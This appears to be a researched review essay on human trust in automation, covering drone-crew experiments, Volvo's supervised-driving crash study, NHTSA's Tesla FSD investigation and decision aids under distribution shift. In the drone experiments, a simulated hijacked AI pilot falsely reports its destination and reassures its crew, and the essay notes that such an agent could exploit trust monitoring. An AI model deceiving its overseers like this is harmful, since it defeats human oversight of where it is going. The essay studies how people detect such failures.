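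Crews had similar average results for automation and autonomy failures, but as the missions went on, they got better at handling automation failures and worse at handling autonomy failures. Practice can explain the improvement, since a crew that has once replaced the information from a dead display knows what to do the next time. The decline needs another explanation, because the crews had already seen the pilot make mistakes several times.

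### Why one response does not fit all three faults

The three kinds of fault call for different responses, and a response that solves one can waste time on another.

| Fault | What the crew can observe | What solves it |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding | The pilot keeps asking for information it already has, or flies at the wrong speed or altitude | Send the correct information until the pilot applies it |
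| Missing display | Flight information disappears from somebody's screen, or a message will not send | Get the information, or send the message, through another crew member |
| Deceptive message | The pilot reports the right destination while the drone heads for an enemy waypoint | Compare the report with the drone's position and alert intelligence |

In one failure, the navigator sends the pilot a speed limit and the pilot responds by asking for the speed limit. The message was fine, so the navigator should send it again, perhaps more than once. If the crew gives up on the pilot and moves on, it will lose the target. Johnson and colleagues used this fault in their later training study, along with a less obvious version in which the pilot accepts the message and then flies at the wrong speed or altitude. Repeating the message doesn't help with the second version until a crew member notices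 the error, which requires checking the drone's actual speed or altitude instead of assuming that the pilot understood.

Persistence does not help when a communication link fails. In one of the automation failures, the photographer received an error message at every attempt to message the pilot. The navigator could still reach both of them, so the photographer had to ask the navigator to pass the message on. This fault has little to do with the pilot's judgement, so the crew's trust in the pilot hardly matters. The crew needs to know who can see which information and who can still reach whom.

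Repeating a correction doesn't help during the cyberattack. The pilot might ask about the next target as usual while already flying towards hostile territory, and if somebody objected, it might claim to be following the correction. A crew that kept sending the right waypoint would therefore keep receiving reassuring answers while its time ran out. Sending the correction through another crew member wouldn't help either, because the hijacked pilot would still be the one replying. Someone had to compare what the pilot wrote with where the drone was going, trust the drone's position over the pilot's messages, and write to an intelligence officer outside the crew.

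During training, the experimenters had pointed out the enemy waypoint to the navigators and told them to report any approach to it. Thirteen of the 22 crews still failed to respond in time. By then, they had flown nine missions without needing that instruction, which they had heard at least a week earlier.

The crew therefore needs to believe that the pilot can eventually understand a message, but be ready to doubt its account of where it is going. Lee and See's notion of specificity, how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment, describes this better than a general level of trust. A person who rates the statement "I trusted the pilot" 4 out of 5 might hold either of these attitudes, or neither.

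Unfamiliar faults may also require messages that a crew has never sent before. Lematta (2019), in *Exploratory Team Cognition and Resilience in Human Agent Teaming*, studied messages that were unique in a crew's history, either in their content or in their combination of sender and recipient. When the link broke, for example, the photographer's first request for the navigator to relay something to the pilot would count. Crews generally sent more of these messages in missions that introduced a new kind of failure, and the best crews sent more of them than the middling ones. Lematta had predicted that the best crews would also send more than the weakest ones, but reported a difference only from the middle group. The best crews might have sent more because their routine work was going well, which left them more time to experiment.

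In the last mission, for example, one crew wrote more during each of the three failures and overcame them all. Another overcame the automation failure, but its navigator sent nothing during the autonomy failure, and the crew did not stop the hijacked drone.

### What happened to trust in the pilot

McNeese and colleagues gave crews a 25-item questionnaire after the fourth and tenth missions. Average trust in the pilot fell from 4.09 to 3.54 on a five-point scale where 5 meant "strongly agree", according to the paper's results section. The methods section reverses the scale, however, and if the methods section is correct, trust in the pilot rose.

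The version in the results section is much more plausible. When asked whether they would be comfortable handing over a critical task without being able to monitor it, participants averaged 2.67 for the pilot and 3.63 for their human crewmate. When asked whether they wanted a good way to monitor their teammate, they averaged 4.18 for the pilot and 3.30 for the crewmate. If a high score means agreement, people trusted each other more than a machine that kept making mistakes, as one would expect, whereas the reverse reading would mean they trusted the machine more.

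The statistical evidence for the fall in trust is also slightly weaker than the text suggests. McNeese and colleagues call the change between sessions significant at the 5% level, but their results table gives p = .051. The difference between .049 and .051 has no practical importance, and the training study, which states its scale clearly, also found that trust fell in crews that were not warned about the pilot's faults. Trust therefore probably fell, though exactly how much is less certain.

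The evidence linking trust to performance is weaker. The researchers sorted the crews into low, medium and high performers by their scores and the number of failures they overcame, leaving out two crews that scored well but overcame few failures. Average trust did not differ significantly between the three groups (p = .715). Only one of the individual items that did differ concerned the pilot, and it measured whether people would tell the pilot about their own mistakes. Low performers averaged 3.31 on this item, medium performers 4.35 and high performers 3.79, so the best crews were in the middle. The researchers marked the difference between the low and medium groups as significant, but with 25 items, one such difference could easily arise by chance.

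McNeese and colleagues write that low trust causes performance problems, but they also ask whether poor performance might lower trust. We can't tell from the experiment, because participants rated the pilot after flying with it. A bad session could have lowered their trust, or something else, such as a navigator who wrote confusing messages, could have harmed both trust and performance. People in the weakest crews also trusted their human crewmate less. They averaged 4.00 for wanting to keep an eye on the other person, compared with 2.50 in the best crews. A frustrating day may have lowered their opinion of everyone involved.

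Cohen and colleagues found that the decline in trust depended on a person's role. After the first session, photographers trusted the pilot more than navigators did. By the end of the second, photographers' trust had fallen significantly and the two roles no longer differed. Photographers may have seen the pilot's faults more clearly because they have to negotiate speed and altitude with it at every target, while navigators mostly send it information.

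An earlier analysis of these crews, led by Mustafa Demir, linked the decline in trust to the autonomy failures and not to the automation failures. People apparently did not blame the pilot for a dead display. According to Bhatti and colleagues, the same analysis found that crews with moderate trust recovered better from autonomy failures than those with very high or very low trust. People who trust the pilot too much may not notice that it has misunderstood them, and people who trust it too little may stop trying to correct it. Repeated failures may also have worn down crews' willingness to try again, which might explain why they got worse at handling autonomy failures over time. But nobody randomly assigned crews to a level of trust, so this explanation is plausible but rests on a correlation.

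### Two kinds of training

Johnson and colleagues began the training study by comparing the three most effective crews in this experiment with the three least effective. They concluded that crews needed to share information at the right time when automation failed and to persist when autonomy failed, which required recognising a failure without giving up on the pilot. They designed one kind of training for each need and tested both against ordinary training, with ten new crews in each group. The pilot was again a hidden experimenter.

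All 30 crews completed a 30-minute slideshow and a 40-minute practice mission, which taught them their roles and how to write to the pilot. The researchers changed parts of this training for two of the groups.

Calibration training was meant to give people realistic expectations. The slides described the pilot as "still in development", warned that it was prone to mistakes and malfunctions, and explained that people would need to be persistent. During the practice mission, the pilot was slow to respond, and a researcher prompted participants to resend their message because the pilot might be malfunctioning.

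Coordination training was meant to get people into the habit of sharing information before the pilot asked for it. The slides explained what each crew member could see and encouraged everyone to pass on essential information. During the practice session, the pilot sent or requested information for each photograph after 20 seconds, instead of the 60 it waited with other groups. For example, if the navigator had not sent the restrictions for a target by then, the pilot asked for them. Once the real missions began, the pilot went back to waiting 60 seconds.

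Each crew then flew five missions. The first had no failures, and the next four had two each, in the same order for everyone:

| Mission | First failure | Second failure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Photographer loses flight information | Pilot keeps asking for information it has received |
| 3 | Pilot loses flight information | Pilot applies the wrong speed and altitude |
| 4 | Pilot loses flight information and leaves before the photograph | Photographer cannot send messages to the pilot |
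| 5 | All six of the crew's screens shut down in turn | Cyberattack |

The researchers left the first failure in mission 4 out of the analysis because it combined both types. They counted the cyberattack as an autonomy failure, whereas McNeese and colleagues had treated it as a separate category. That left four automation failures and three autonomy failures per crew.

### What the training changed

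Johnson and colleagues expected coordination training to help with automation failures and calibration training to help with autonomy failures. Neither prediction held.

| Outcome | Coordination training, compared with ordinary training | Calibration training, compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Automation failures overcome | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Autonomy failures overcome | More (p = .024) | No improvement |
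| Efficiency at each target | Higher (p = .007) | No significant difference |
| Anticipation ratio | Higher (p = .030) | No significant difference |
| "I trusted the pilot", after mission 5 | No significant difference | Higher (p = .002) |
| Longer trust questionnaire | No effect | No effect |

Coordination training helped crews overcome autonomy failures. Crews who received it also handled targets more efficiently and had a higher anticipation ratio, meaning they sent more information for each request. These benefits lasted through five missions after a single practice flight.

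Crews with coordination training had a significantly higher anticipation ratio than crews with calibration training, but not significantly higher target efficiency (p = .160). For the autonomy failures, the researchers compared coordination training with ordinary training. The results therefore support coordination training over ordinary training, but do not establish that it works better than calibration training when the pilot fails.

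Johnson and colleagues attribute the benefit to entrainment, in which the quicker pilot in the practice mission set the habit. The pilot used the same script with all three groups after training, so the later differences must have started with the navigators and photographers. But they had also seen slides that explained what their teammates could see and encouraged them to share it. The slides alone might have produced much of the benefit. A study could test this by showing one group only the slides and having another only fly with the quicker pilot.

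The anticipation ratio also needs careful interpretation, because it can rise sharply with a fairly small change in behaviour. If the navigator sends a speed limit within 60 seconds, the pilot never has to request it, so one early message adds a push and removes a pull. Requests are also useful during failures. A photographer whose display has failed has to ask for the missing numbers, and other research on human-autonomy teams found requests for information particularly important in such situations.

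Coordination training did not measurably help teams handle automation failures (p = .853 for the difference between the three groups). Johnson and colleagues suggest that it taught only the routine sequence of information, negotiation and feedback. When a link breaks or a display is missing, people have to leave that sequence, and the training gave them no practice in doing so. They suggest perturbation training instead, in which instructors deliberately disrupt a team's usual way of coordinating. In earlier studies, it prepared all-human teams for new conditions.

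Comparing the two experiments also suggests that people learn specific solutions more easily than general flexibility. In the ten-mission experiment, the same few kinds of automation failure recurred, and crews got better at handling them. In the training study, every automation failure was different, and crews did worse in mission 4 than in mission 2. The later failures were also more complex, so novelty was not the only difficulty. Still, an organisation that trains its crews on one display fault shouldn't assume they are ready for a different one.

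### Whether calibrated trust had anything to guide

After calibration training, people's agreement with "I trusted the pilot" stayed about the same from the first mission to the last, and by the end it was higher than in both other groups. Yet these crews overcame no more autonomy failures than those with ordinary training. Johnson and colleagues argue that calibrated trust is useful when it helps a person choose between courses of action, and that these crews had no real choice. Only the pilot could fly the drone, so the others could either rely on it or give up.

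This is right about flying. If nobody else can fly the drone, even a perfectly accurate view of the pilot won't change who flies it.

But a crew still had several decisions to make, so somebody who had learned to doubt the pilot could act usefully on that doubt. The crew could check the drone's speed after sending a message or assume that the pilot had understood, and it could send a correction a third time or move on to the next target. During the cyberattack, the correct response was to write to intelligence, which did not require flight controls.

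The success of coordination training is also hard to reconcile with this explanation. Crews with that training had no flight controls either, but they overcame more autonomy failures than crews with ordinary training, so people evidently could do better without taking over. Calibration training even recommended persistence and had people practise sending a message again, which was the solution to two of the three autonomy failures.

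The rehearsal may have been too easy. The pilot didn't answer, which is an obvious fault, and a researcher told the participants how to respond. In the real missions nobody prompted them, and the fault was harder to notice when the pilot accepted a message and then flew at the wrong altitude. A better rehearsal would include this less visible fault and let the crew find it without help.

It is also doubtful that the training improved calibration. A rating that hardly moves through four missions of failures doesn't show that people's trust matched what the pilot could do. If the warning had lowered people's expectations, these crews should have trusted the pilot less than the others after mission 1, before anything went wrong. But the significant difference that Johnson and colleagues report came after mission 5, when these crews trusted the pilot more. People may simply have forgiven faults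 in a system that the slides had described as unfinished. That could help a crew keep trying, but it doesn't mean they knew when to doubt the pilot.

The longer questionnaire adds to this doubt, because training had no significant effect on its separate ratings of the pilot's ability, integrity and benevolence (concern for its teammates' interests). People can change their rating of one general statement without changing their beliefs about what the pilot is good at, and those beliefs would help them decide when to check it.

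The study might also have been too small to detect a moderate benefit. Each group had ten crews, and each crew faced three autonomy failures, for a total of 30 attempts per group. If crews with ordinary training overcame 60% of the failures, another group would have to overcome about 83% for the difference to be statistically significant, even if all 30 attempts are treated as independent. A worthwhile improvement from 60% to 70% would probably go undetected.

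The lack of an alternative is therefore at most part of the answer. To test this explanation, researchers could give half the crews a backup autopilot that the navigator can switch on, and give half of each group calibration training. If Johnson and colleagues are right, the training should help only the crews with a backup. The experiment should also record when somebody first notices a fault, separately from when the crew solves it. A crew that spots every deception after eight minutes and runs out of time needs different training from one that never suspects anything.

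The study should also have reported the cyberattack separately. Because it counted the attack together with the two misunderstandings, we can't tell whether coordination training helped people detect a false report or only helped them get correct information to a confused pilot. Sharing information early would plausibly help with a confused pilot, but it would do little against one that falsely reports its destination, unless it also led people to look at the map more often.

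### Reading trust from a crew's messages

Participants in both experiments reported their trust only twice, so their answers cannot show which failure changed their trust. In a thesis on measuring trust in human-autonomy teams, Bhatti (2021) makes the general point that questionnaires capture trust after the fact or at one moment. Asking after every failure would interrupt the crew and might make them suspicious. Researchers in the same laboratory have therefore looked for signs of trust in the messages that crews already write.

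Bhatti and colleagues counted how often people sent each teammate information without being asked. Their 30 crews appear to be the ones from the training study, with the three training groups combined. The researchers proposed that people send more of these messages to teammates they trust, or come to trust teammates who send them, so counting the messages might be a way to measure trust.

The navigator sent the pilot more unprompted information in the missions with failures than in the routine one, while trust in the pilot fell. A navigator who thinks the pilot is struggling has a good reason to send it more help, so it would be wrong to take the extra messages as a sign of rising trust. The pilot's script didn't allow it to volunteer information, so we can't tell from the study whether a more forthcoming pilot would have kept the crew's trust.

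The findings on trust between the two people are harder to interpret. Bhatti and colleagues conclude that this trust tended to rise in the missions with failures, but also report that navigators trusted photographers significantly more in the routine mission. The routine mission also always came first, so practice could account for part of the increase in messages.

Cohen and colleagues looked instead at how people in the ten-mission experiment wrote about the pilot. They counted a message as humanlike if it called the pilot "he" or "she", asked about its feelings, or used words such as "please" and "sorry", and as objectifying if it called the pilot "it" or "synthetic agent". The message templates contained neither kind of language, so people had to add it themselves. Humanlike language was less common in missions 8 and 9 than in mission 2, and objectifying language increased between the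 first mission and the last. These changes roughly follow the decline in trust, and may mean that people gradually came to see the pilot as a tool.

The evidence is only suggestive, because the overall tests found no significant differences between missions. The trends come from comparing individual pairs of missions. Ten missions make 45 pairs for each kind of language, so at the usual 5% threshold, one would expect two or three apparent differences per kind even if nothing had changed. Cohen and colleagues report four for humanlike language and three for objectifying language, which isn't many more. They call the analysis exploratory and recommend a validation study.

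Both kinds of language increased sharply in the last mission, during the cyberattack. The emergency may have led people to depart from their templates and write more freely. That explanation is simpler than treating humanlike language as a sign of trust and objectifying language as a sign of distrust, which would make a rise in both hard to interpret. Freer writing could itself be a useful warning sign that the crew had met something unfamiliar, even if nobody had said so. Research on the subject continues, including a paper by Cohen and others on personifying and objectifying language in teams with a machine member, in the *Interaction Studies* special issue *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Human-AI Team Trust* (2026).

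Cohen and colleagues suggest that an agent could monitor such language and offer an explanation or an apology when its crew seems to be losing trust. After an honest misunderstanding, this might keep people from giving up on the agent too early. During a cyberattack it would be dangerous, because a hijacked pilot could use the same signal to notice its crew's suspicion and reassure them. A warning based on the crew's language should therefore go to the human crew members or to someone outside the crew, not only to the pilot.

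## Drivers who saw the hazard and did not intervene

Unlike the drone's navigator, a driver who supervises a partly automated car can steer or brake at any moment. Yet in a test-track study by researchers at Volvo Cars, more than a quarter of the drivers crashed into an obstacle while looking at it. This suggests that lack of an alternative is not the only reason people let a failing partner carry on.

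### Thirty minutes of good driving, then an obstacle

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes three experiments in which 106 drivers each supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes. The vehicle in front then moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag. The test car would not avoid the object, so the driver had to steer or brake.

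The researchers tried reminders to supervise, which kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, and explicit instructions about the system's limits and drivers' responsibility to supervise it. Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers in the crash analysis (28%, 95% confidence interval about 19% to 39%) hit the object while looking at it.

The safeguards may have prevented some crashes even though 28% of drivers crashed. If the instructions had cut the crash rate from 50% to that level, Victor and colleagues could still have reported that instructions failed to prevent 28% of drivers from crashing. The figure also combines two obstacles, a stationary car and a garbage bag, and a driver who recognises the bag may reasonably prefer hitting it to swerving.

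Pipkorn, Victor and Dozza (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, studied what appear to be the same 76 drivers. They recorded when each driver showed surprise, put their hands on the wheel, steered and braked. Those who crashed were generally later at every step, including surprise, so slow hand movements can't fully explain the crashes. Many of these drivers seem to have realised late that anything was wrong.

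These drivers may have failed to intervene because they trusted the car. *How do we know the driver is in the loop* (Ljung Aust, 2020), a set of slides by one of the Volvo researchers, compared trust ratings from the 21 drivers who crashed with those from the 55 who did not. Earlier work cited in *Do you trust me?*, a study of how drivers respond when an automated car swerves, also linked higher trust to slower takeovers and to drivers doing nothing at all.

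### Why watching the road was not enough

To avoid the obstacle, a driver has to see it, predict that the car won't avoid it, and steer or brake in time. The attention reminders mostly addressed the first step, but the drivers in the crashes that Victor and colleagues describe had already seen the obstacle.

*Great expectations* (Engström, Bärgman and colleagues, 2017) explains driving with a theory in which the brain continuously predicts what will happen and tries to keep its prediction errors small. A driver in manual control who sees a stationary car ahead expects to hit it unless they brake, so they brake. But after watching an automated car handle everything for half an hour, a driver may expect it to handle the stationary car too. They see the obstacle clearly, but nothing contradicts their expectation until the automated car fails to slow down when it should.

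By then it may be too late. Suppose, using invented numbers, an obstacle appears four seconds before impact and the car normally starts braking two seconds before impact. A driver who waits for the car needs another 0.75 seconds to be sure it isn't braking. A driver who expects to have to act needs one second after seeing the obstacle to decide. Steering around the obstacle takes 1.5 seconds with hands on the wheel and 2 seconds otherwise.

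| Driver | Sees the obstacle | Decides to act | Time left | Time needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watches the road, waits for the car to brake, hands on the wheel | 0 s | 2.75 s | 1.25 s | 1.5 s | Crash |
| Looks away for a second, expects to act, hands on the wheel | 1 s | 2 s | 2 s | 1.5 s | No crash |
| Watches the road, expects to act, hands off the wheel | 0 s | 1 s | 3 s | 2 s | No crash |

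The first driver would pass any test of attention but still crashes, while the second looks away at the worst moment and has half a second to spare. A car could therefore rate the first driver as the safer of the two when the opposite is true. Looking away is still risky, since a longer glance would leave the second driver no time either.

Waiting is also fairly reasonable, because for the first two seconds a car that is about to brake looks the same as one that isn't. A driver who always intervened early would be safe, but would override the car at every obstacle and lose much of the benefit of having it drive. Telling drivers to "stay ready" doesn't tell them when to intervene.

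### Which safeguard addresses which failure

| Safeguard | Failure it mainly addresses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze monitoring | Looking | The driver watches the obstacle and expects the car to brake |
| Hands-on-wheel checks | Response time | The driver's hands rest on the wheel until it is too late |
| Explicit limits | Prediction | The driver doesn't recognise that a limit applies now |
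| Early warnings | Prediction, and looking if the driver can hear them | The car doesn't detect its own trouble, or warns too late |

In the example, keeping hands on the wheel saves half a second. That would be enough for a driver who decides slightly too late, but not for the one in the first row. A check on the wheel also can't distinguish a driver who is steering from one who is only resting a hand on it.

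Telling drivers explicitly what the car can't handle addresses the right problem, but drivers must still recognise when a limit applies, which is difficult. If a manual warns that the car may not react to stationary objects, the driver has to remember the warning, realise that the shape ahead is stationary, and act on the warning despite having watched the car cope for half an hour. Similarly, a general warning about the autonomous pilot did not help Johnson and colleagues' drone crews overcome its failures.

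An early warning can give the driver information about the present case. If the car in the example sounded an alarm one second after the obstacle appeared, the driver who was waiting could decide a second later and have two seconds left, which is enough to intervene even with hands off the wheel. An alarm one second before impact would be useless. But the car can only warn about a problem it has detected, and the obstacles it fails to brake for may well be the ones it has not detected.

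Victor and colleagues recommend that automation either not rely on the driver at all, as a driverless taxi attempts, or make unmistakably clear that it is an assistance system and needs an active driver who shares control. Sharing control does more than instructing the driver, because a driver who steers a little all the time keeps making the predictions that a passive supervisor stops making, and doesn't have to work out exactly when to intervene.

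### Whether the result applies to ordinary roads

People on a test track may assume that the experimenters won't let them get hurt. Some of the 21 drivers could have been trusting Volvo's safety staff more than the car. If so, the crash rate would be too high an estimate for real traffic.

The drivers in *Do you trust me?*, a Wizard of Oz study, had a couple of hours of experience on public roads. When the car then swerved around a suddenly revealed hazard, most did not intervene. So people can quickly become passive outside a test track. But the car was dealing with the hazard, so not intervening may have been right. The researchers also inferred trust from the lack of intervention without asking drivers about it, but a driver might do nothing because they are startled.

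A crash rate from supervised driving also doesn't show how many of the same people would have crashed while driving by hand. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, compares manual driving with Level 2 driving, in which the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. In three events where a hazard developed, supervising drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later than manual drivers and had less time left before a collision. Most manual drivers acted before the hazard forced them to.

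The same study found little sign that supervising drivers looked at hazards later than manual drivers did. It reports one difference in when people first looked, for a pedestrian who caused no conflict, and the researchers warn that this may be due to chance. A small delay in looking remains possible, but if the problem lies in prediction, we would expect supervising drivers to look at about the same time as manual drivers and act later.

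Massironi, Petilli and colleagues (2025), in *Prepared for the expected but unready for the unexpected*, found that people in a virtual driving simulation braked more slowly when their expectations about distractors were not met, though they kept their lane more precisely. Expecting a distraction is different from expecting a car to brake by itself, so the finding supports the general idea that expectations affect braking but is little evidence of how often supervisors crash.

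Another objection is that each driver on the test track faced only one surprise. A driver who has had to swerve once would probably react sooner the next time, so the 28% describes a first encounter and shouldn't be used for drivers who have seen their car fail in the same way before. First encounters still matter a great deal with a very reliable car, because an owner may drive for years before having one. Repeating the surprise with each driver would give better statistics, but about repeat encounters, which are less important for such a car.

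The effect of months of ownership is harder to predict. Owners may see enough small mistakes to become wary, or enough smooth driving to stop watching. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, studied 29 volunteers who each drove a 2017 Volvo with partial automation for four weeks. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, the institute's account of this and related work, concludes that not all drivers pay the attention these systems require. Failing to look therefore remains a problem outside the laboratory, where no experimenter sits in the car.

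The test car is also old by now. Newer systems handle far more situations, and many use cameras to check where the driver is looking, which should keep more drivers watching the road. Better driving makes failures rarer, but that alone doesn't make them easier to predict, and it gives the driver more successes to generalise from. The best-documented current case involves poor visibility for a car's cameras.

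### Tesla's software in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, drives the car while the person at the wheel supervises. It relies entirely on cameras. When Tesla began to abandon radar in mid-2021, it added a "degradation detection system", software meant to detect when the cameras' view is poor and alert the driver. Such a warning could help drivers predict failures if it comes early enough.

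The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation in October 2024 based on four reported crashes. In its first letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), the agency asked mainly about how well the software performs in reduced visibility. By 2026 it was focusing on whether the software detects that it is failing and warns the driver soon enough. This is the better question for a supervised car, because no camera works in every condition and the driver is there to take over when the cameras fail.

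In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more serious stage, covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. The agency's summary of the first stage, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. The alleged defect is that the degradation detection system fails to detect reduced visibility and warn the driver appropriately.

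The agency's findings from the crashes are narrower than this allegation. In the crashes it has reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers also revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of these FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. These findings are preliminary and concern particular crashes. NHTSA has not concluded that the whole fleet has a safety defect, and it still referred to an "alleged defect" in its July 2026 letter to Tesla.

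Calculating a crash rate from the nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles would require knowing how far people drove with the software on, and how much of that was in fog or glare. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024. The agency also believes crashes may have been under-reported, because Tesla described limitations in its data and labelling that prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly.

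### What drivers could have known

NHTSA's July 2026 letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, is the document most directly relevant to prediction. The agency writes that the drivers in the nine crashes may have been unaware either that conditions had inhibited FSD's ability to respond to hazards or that they were responsible for intervening.

A driver who doesn't realise that the cameras' view is poor needs a timely alert. A driver who thinks the car is responsible needs a clearer explanation of their role before setting off, and might misread even a good alert. NHTSA says only that drivers "may have been unaware", so both explanations are hypotheses. The published summaries don't establish where the drivers were looking, or whether they could see the road better than the cameras, since low sun can blind both. If a driver couldn't see the vehicle ahead either, paying more attention would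 not have prevented the crash.

NHTSA also refers to a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It has asked Tesla why, and whether anyone tested how the change affected drivers' ability to respond. A driver who is watching the road as instructed can easily miss a silent yellow message. Tesla might have had a defensible reason, since drivers learn to ignore alarms that go off too often, and NHTSA separately asks about changes meant to reduce false detections and needless braking. Without test results, we can't tell whether the change improved the warning or weakened it.

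NHTSA then lists 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each matches what the system can do. In one, Musk wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", replying to a post that said it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. In another, Tesla said that the software can drive in whiteout conditions. Tesla states in a website footnote that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. A driver could believe both the footnote and the posts, and so accept responsibility for supervising while expecting the car to handle fog. Victor and colleagues produced the same mismatch on their test track through drivers' experience with the car, and Tesla's advertising could add to it.

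The timings may be the most useful data in the request. For each kind of reduced visibility, NHTSA wants to know how long the software takes to recognise the condition after it comes into view, how long it takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert it gives up control. The agency could use these figures to work out how many seconds a driver has, much as in the example above.

### What Tesla has answered and where the case stands

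Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. Tesla concluded that the update may have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which implies that it would probably have made no difference in the other six. NHTSA said in March 2026 that it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which vehicles had it.

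Tesla has been more confident in public, saying in an April 2025 earnings call that a technique called "direct photon-counting" prevents glare from degrading its cameras' performance. NHTSA has asked for a technical description, the test results, and a list of the cars that have it. Even if the claim is right, the technique would not obviously help with fog or dust, which physically block the view.

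Most of Tesla's detailed argument is not public. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its first response secret permanently, arguing that competitors could use them to improve their own vehicles. A later response is entirely confidential, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). Outsiders therefore know Tesla's technical arguments largely through the agency's summaries. Tesla did not immediately respond to a request for comment when the agency upgraded the case, according to Newsday (2026).

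Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August 2026. On 6 August, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests. Those eight include requests for the detailed crash records, the changes made to reduce false detections, and the strategy for keeping drivers ready to intervene. Answers about the yellow alert and what customers understand were still due on 12 August.

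NHTSA must conduct an engineering analysis before it can pursue a recall, according to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*, but it can also close the analysis without one. The investigation was still under way in October 2026, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), which also reports a new crash. A Tesla drove through a closed stretch of freeway in California and hit a parked patrol car, and the driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on. Nobody has independently confirmed that the software was active, and nothing yet ties the crash to poor visibility. If his account is right, he did not see the hazard, and the question for Tesla would be why the car's driver monitoring did not detect that he was asleep.

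## Decision aids given unfamiliar cases

A decision aid is software that recommends an answer and leaves the decision to a person. Its users often have no visible sign of trouble, like the obstacle that drivers could see on Volvo's test track, because the advice looks the same whether the software has learned from thousands of similar cases or none.

### A model used on people unlike its training data

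Suppose a court uses a model to predict whether defendants released before trial will be arrested again or miss their court date. Its developers trained it on defendants aged 25 and over, but the court now also uses it for people aged 18 to 24. The screen shows the same seven facts about every defendant, such as age, prior arrests and type of offence, and displays the predictions in the usual format. Users get no warning that the model was not trained on anyone under 25.

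In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) used US Department of Justice records on 40,551 defendants to test a model on people younger than those it had trained on. The model was right for 68.4% of defendants in the age range it had trained on, but for only 55.0% of the younger ones. Guessing would have been right for 50%.

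Machine learning researchers call this distribution shift: the cases a model is used on differ from those it was trained on. In covariate shift, the mix of cases changes but the relationship between the facts and the outcome stays the same. In concept shift, the relationship itself changes. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from *Dive into Deep Learning*, illustrates concept shift with the names for soft drinks, which vary across the United States, so a translation that is right in one region may be wrong in another. The court might face both kinds at once, because it sees more young defendants than the model's developers did, and three prior arrests may mean something different at 19 than at 45.

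A model's confidence may not fall when a case is unfamiliar. Liu and colleagues used linear models, which weight the facts about a case and add them up to get a score. If such a model learns that risk rises steadily as age falls from 60 to 25, it will extend that trend to age 18, and can end up most confident about the people least like those in its training data.

Some shifts in the data are not visible in the case itself. One model for detecting hip fractures relied partly on which scanner and technician had produced the X-ray, according to the *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*. If a hospital bought a new scanner, that model's predictions could get worse even though the X-rays looked ordinary to the radiologist.

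### Whether people noticed the change

Liu and colleagues ran experiments on three prediction tasks, with 1,296 US crowdworkers in each. Every participant judged ten familiar cases and ten unfamiliar ones. In the second task, participants predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, using a model trained on people aged 26 and over. In the third, they guessed a person's profession from an online biography, using a model trained on biographies of at least 281 characters and tested on shorter ones too.

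| Task | Model, familiar cases | Model, unfamiliar cases | People alone, familiar cases | People alone, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking the terms of release | 68.4% | 55.0% | 60.9% | 55.9% |
| Reoffending within two years | 65.5% | 56.1% | 60.0% | 54.5% |
| Profession from a biography | 84.1% | 76.6% | 63.5% | 68.4% |

The researchers expected people to contribute most on unfamiliar cases, where they might spot patterns that no longer made sense. People did significantly worse than the model on familiar cases, whatever help they had. The gap was generally smaller on unfamiliar cases, but no group did significantly better than the model there.

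The table shows that recognising unfamiliar cases would not have been enough to beat the model in every task. If participants had recognised every unfamiliar case and ignored the model in all of them, they would have scored 0.9 percentage points above the model in the first task, but 1.6 below it in the second and 8.2 below it in the third. To do better, they had to know which individual predictions were wrong. The size of the model's drop also doesn't indicate how much it would drop in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the age and length cut-offs that made the drop largest.

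Participants agreed with the models about ten percentage points less often on the younger defendants than on the older ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that people seemed to recognise where the model was more likely to be wrong. But agreement fell in the same way among participants who never saw any predictions and so couldn't have been reacting to the model. Their judgements just differed more from the model's on younger defendants. In the reoffending task, the fall was not significant in two of the three groups that saw predictions while deciding. The predictions may have pulled people's judgements back towards the model's on younger defendants, where the model was less accurate.

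In the biography task, agreement was less than four points higher on the unfamiliar cases. Liu and colleagues think people were less sure of themselves with a very short biography and so turned to the model.

*You'd Better Stop!* (Chiang and Yin, 2021) reports a randomised experiment on covariate shift in which participants relied on the model more for unfamiliar data than for familiar data, although its performance warranted the opposite. Warning participants that the model might do worse on some data reduced their overreliance. Letting them see charts of the data and of the model's performance did not seem to help, perhaps because they had to work out from the charts what the warning stated directly.

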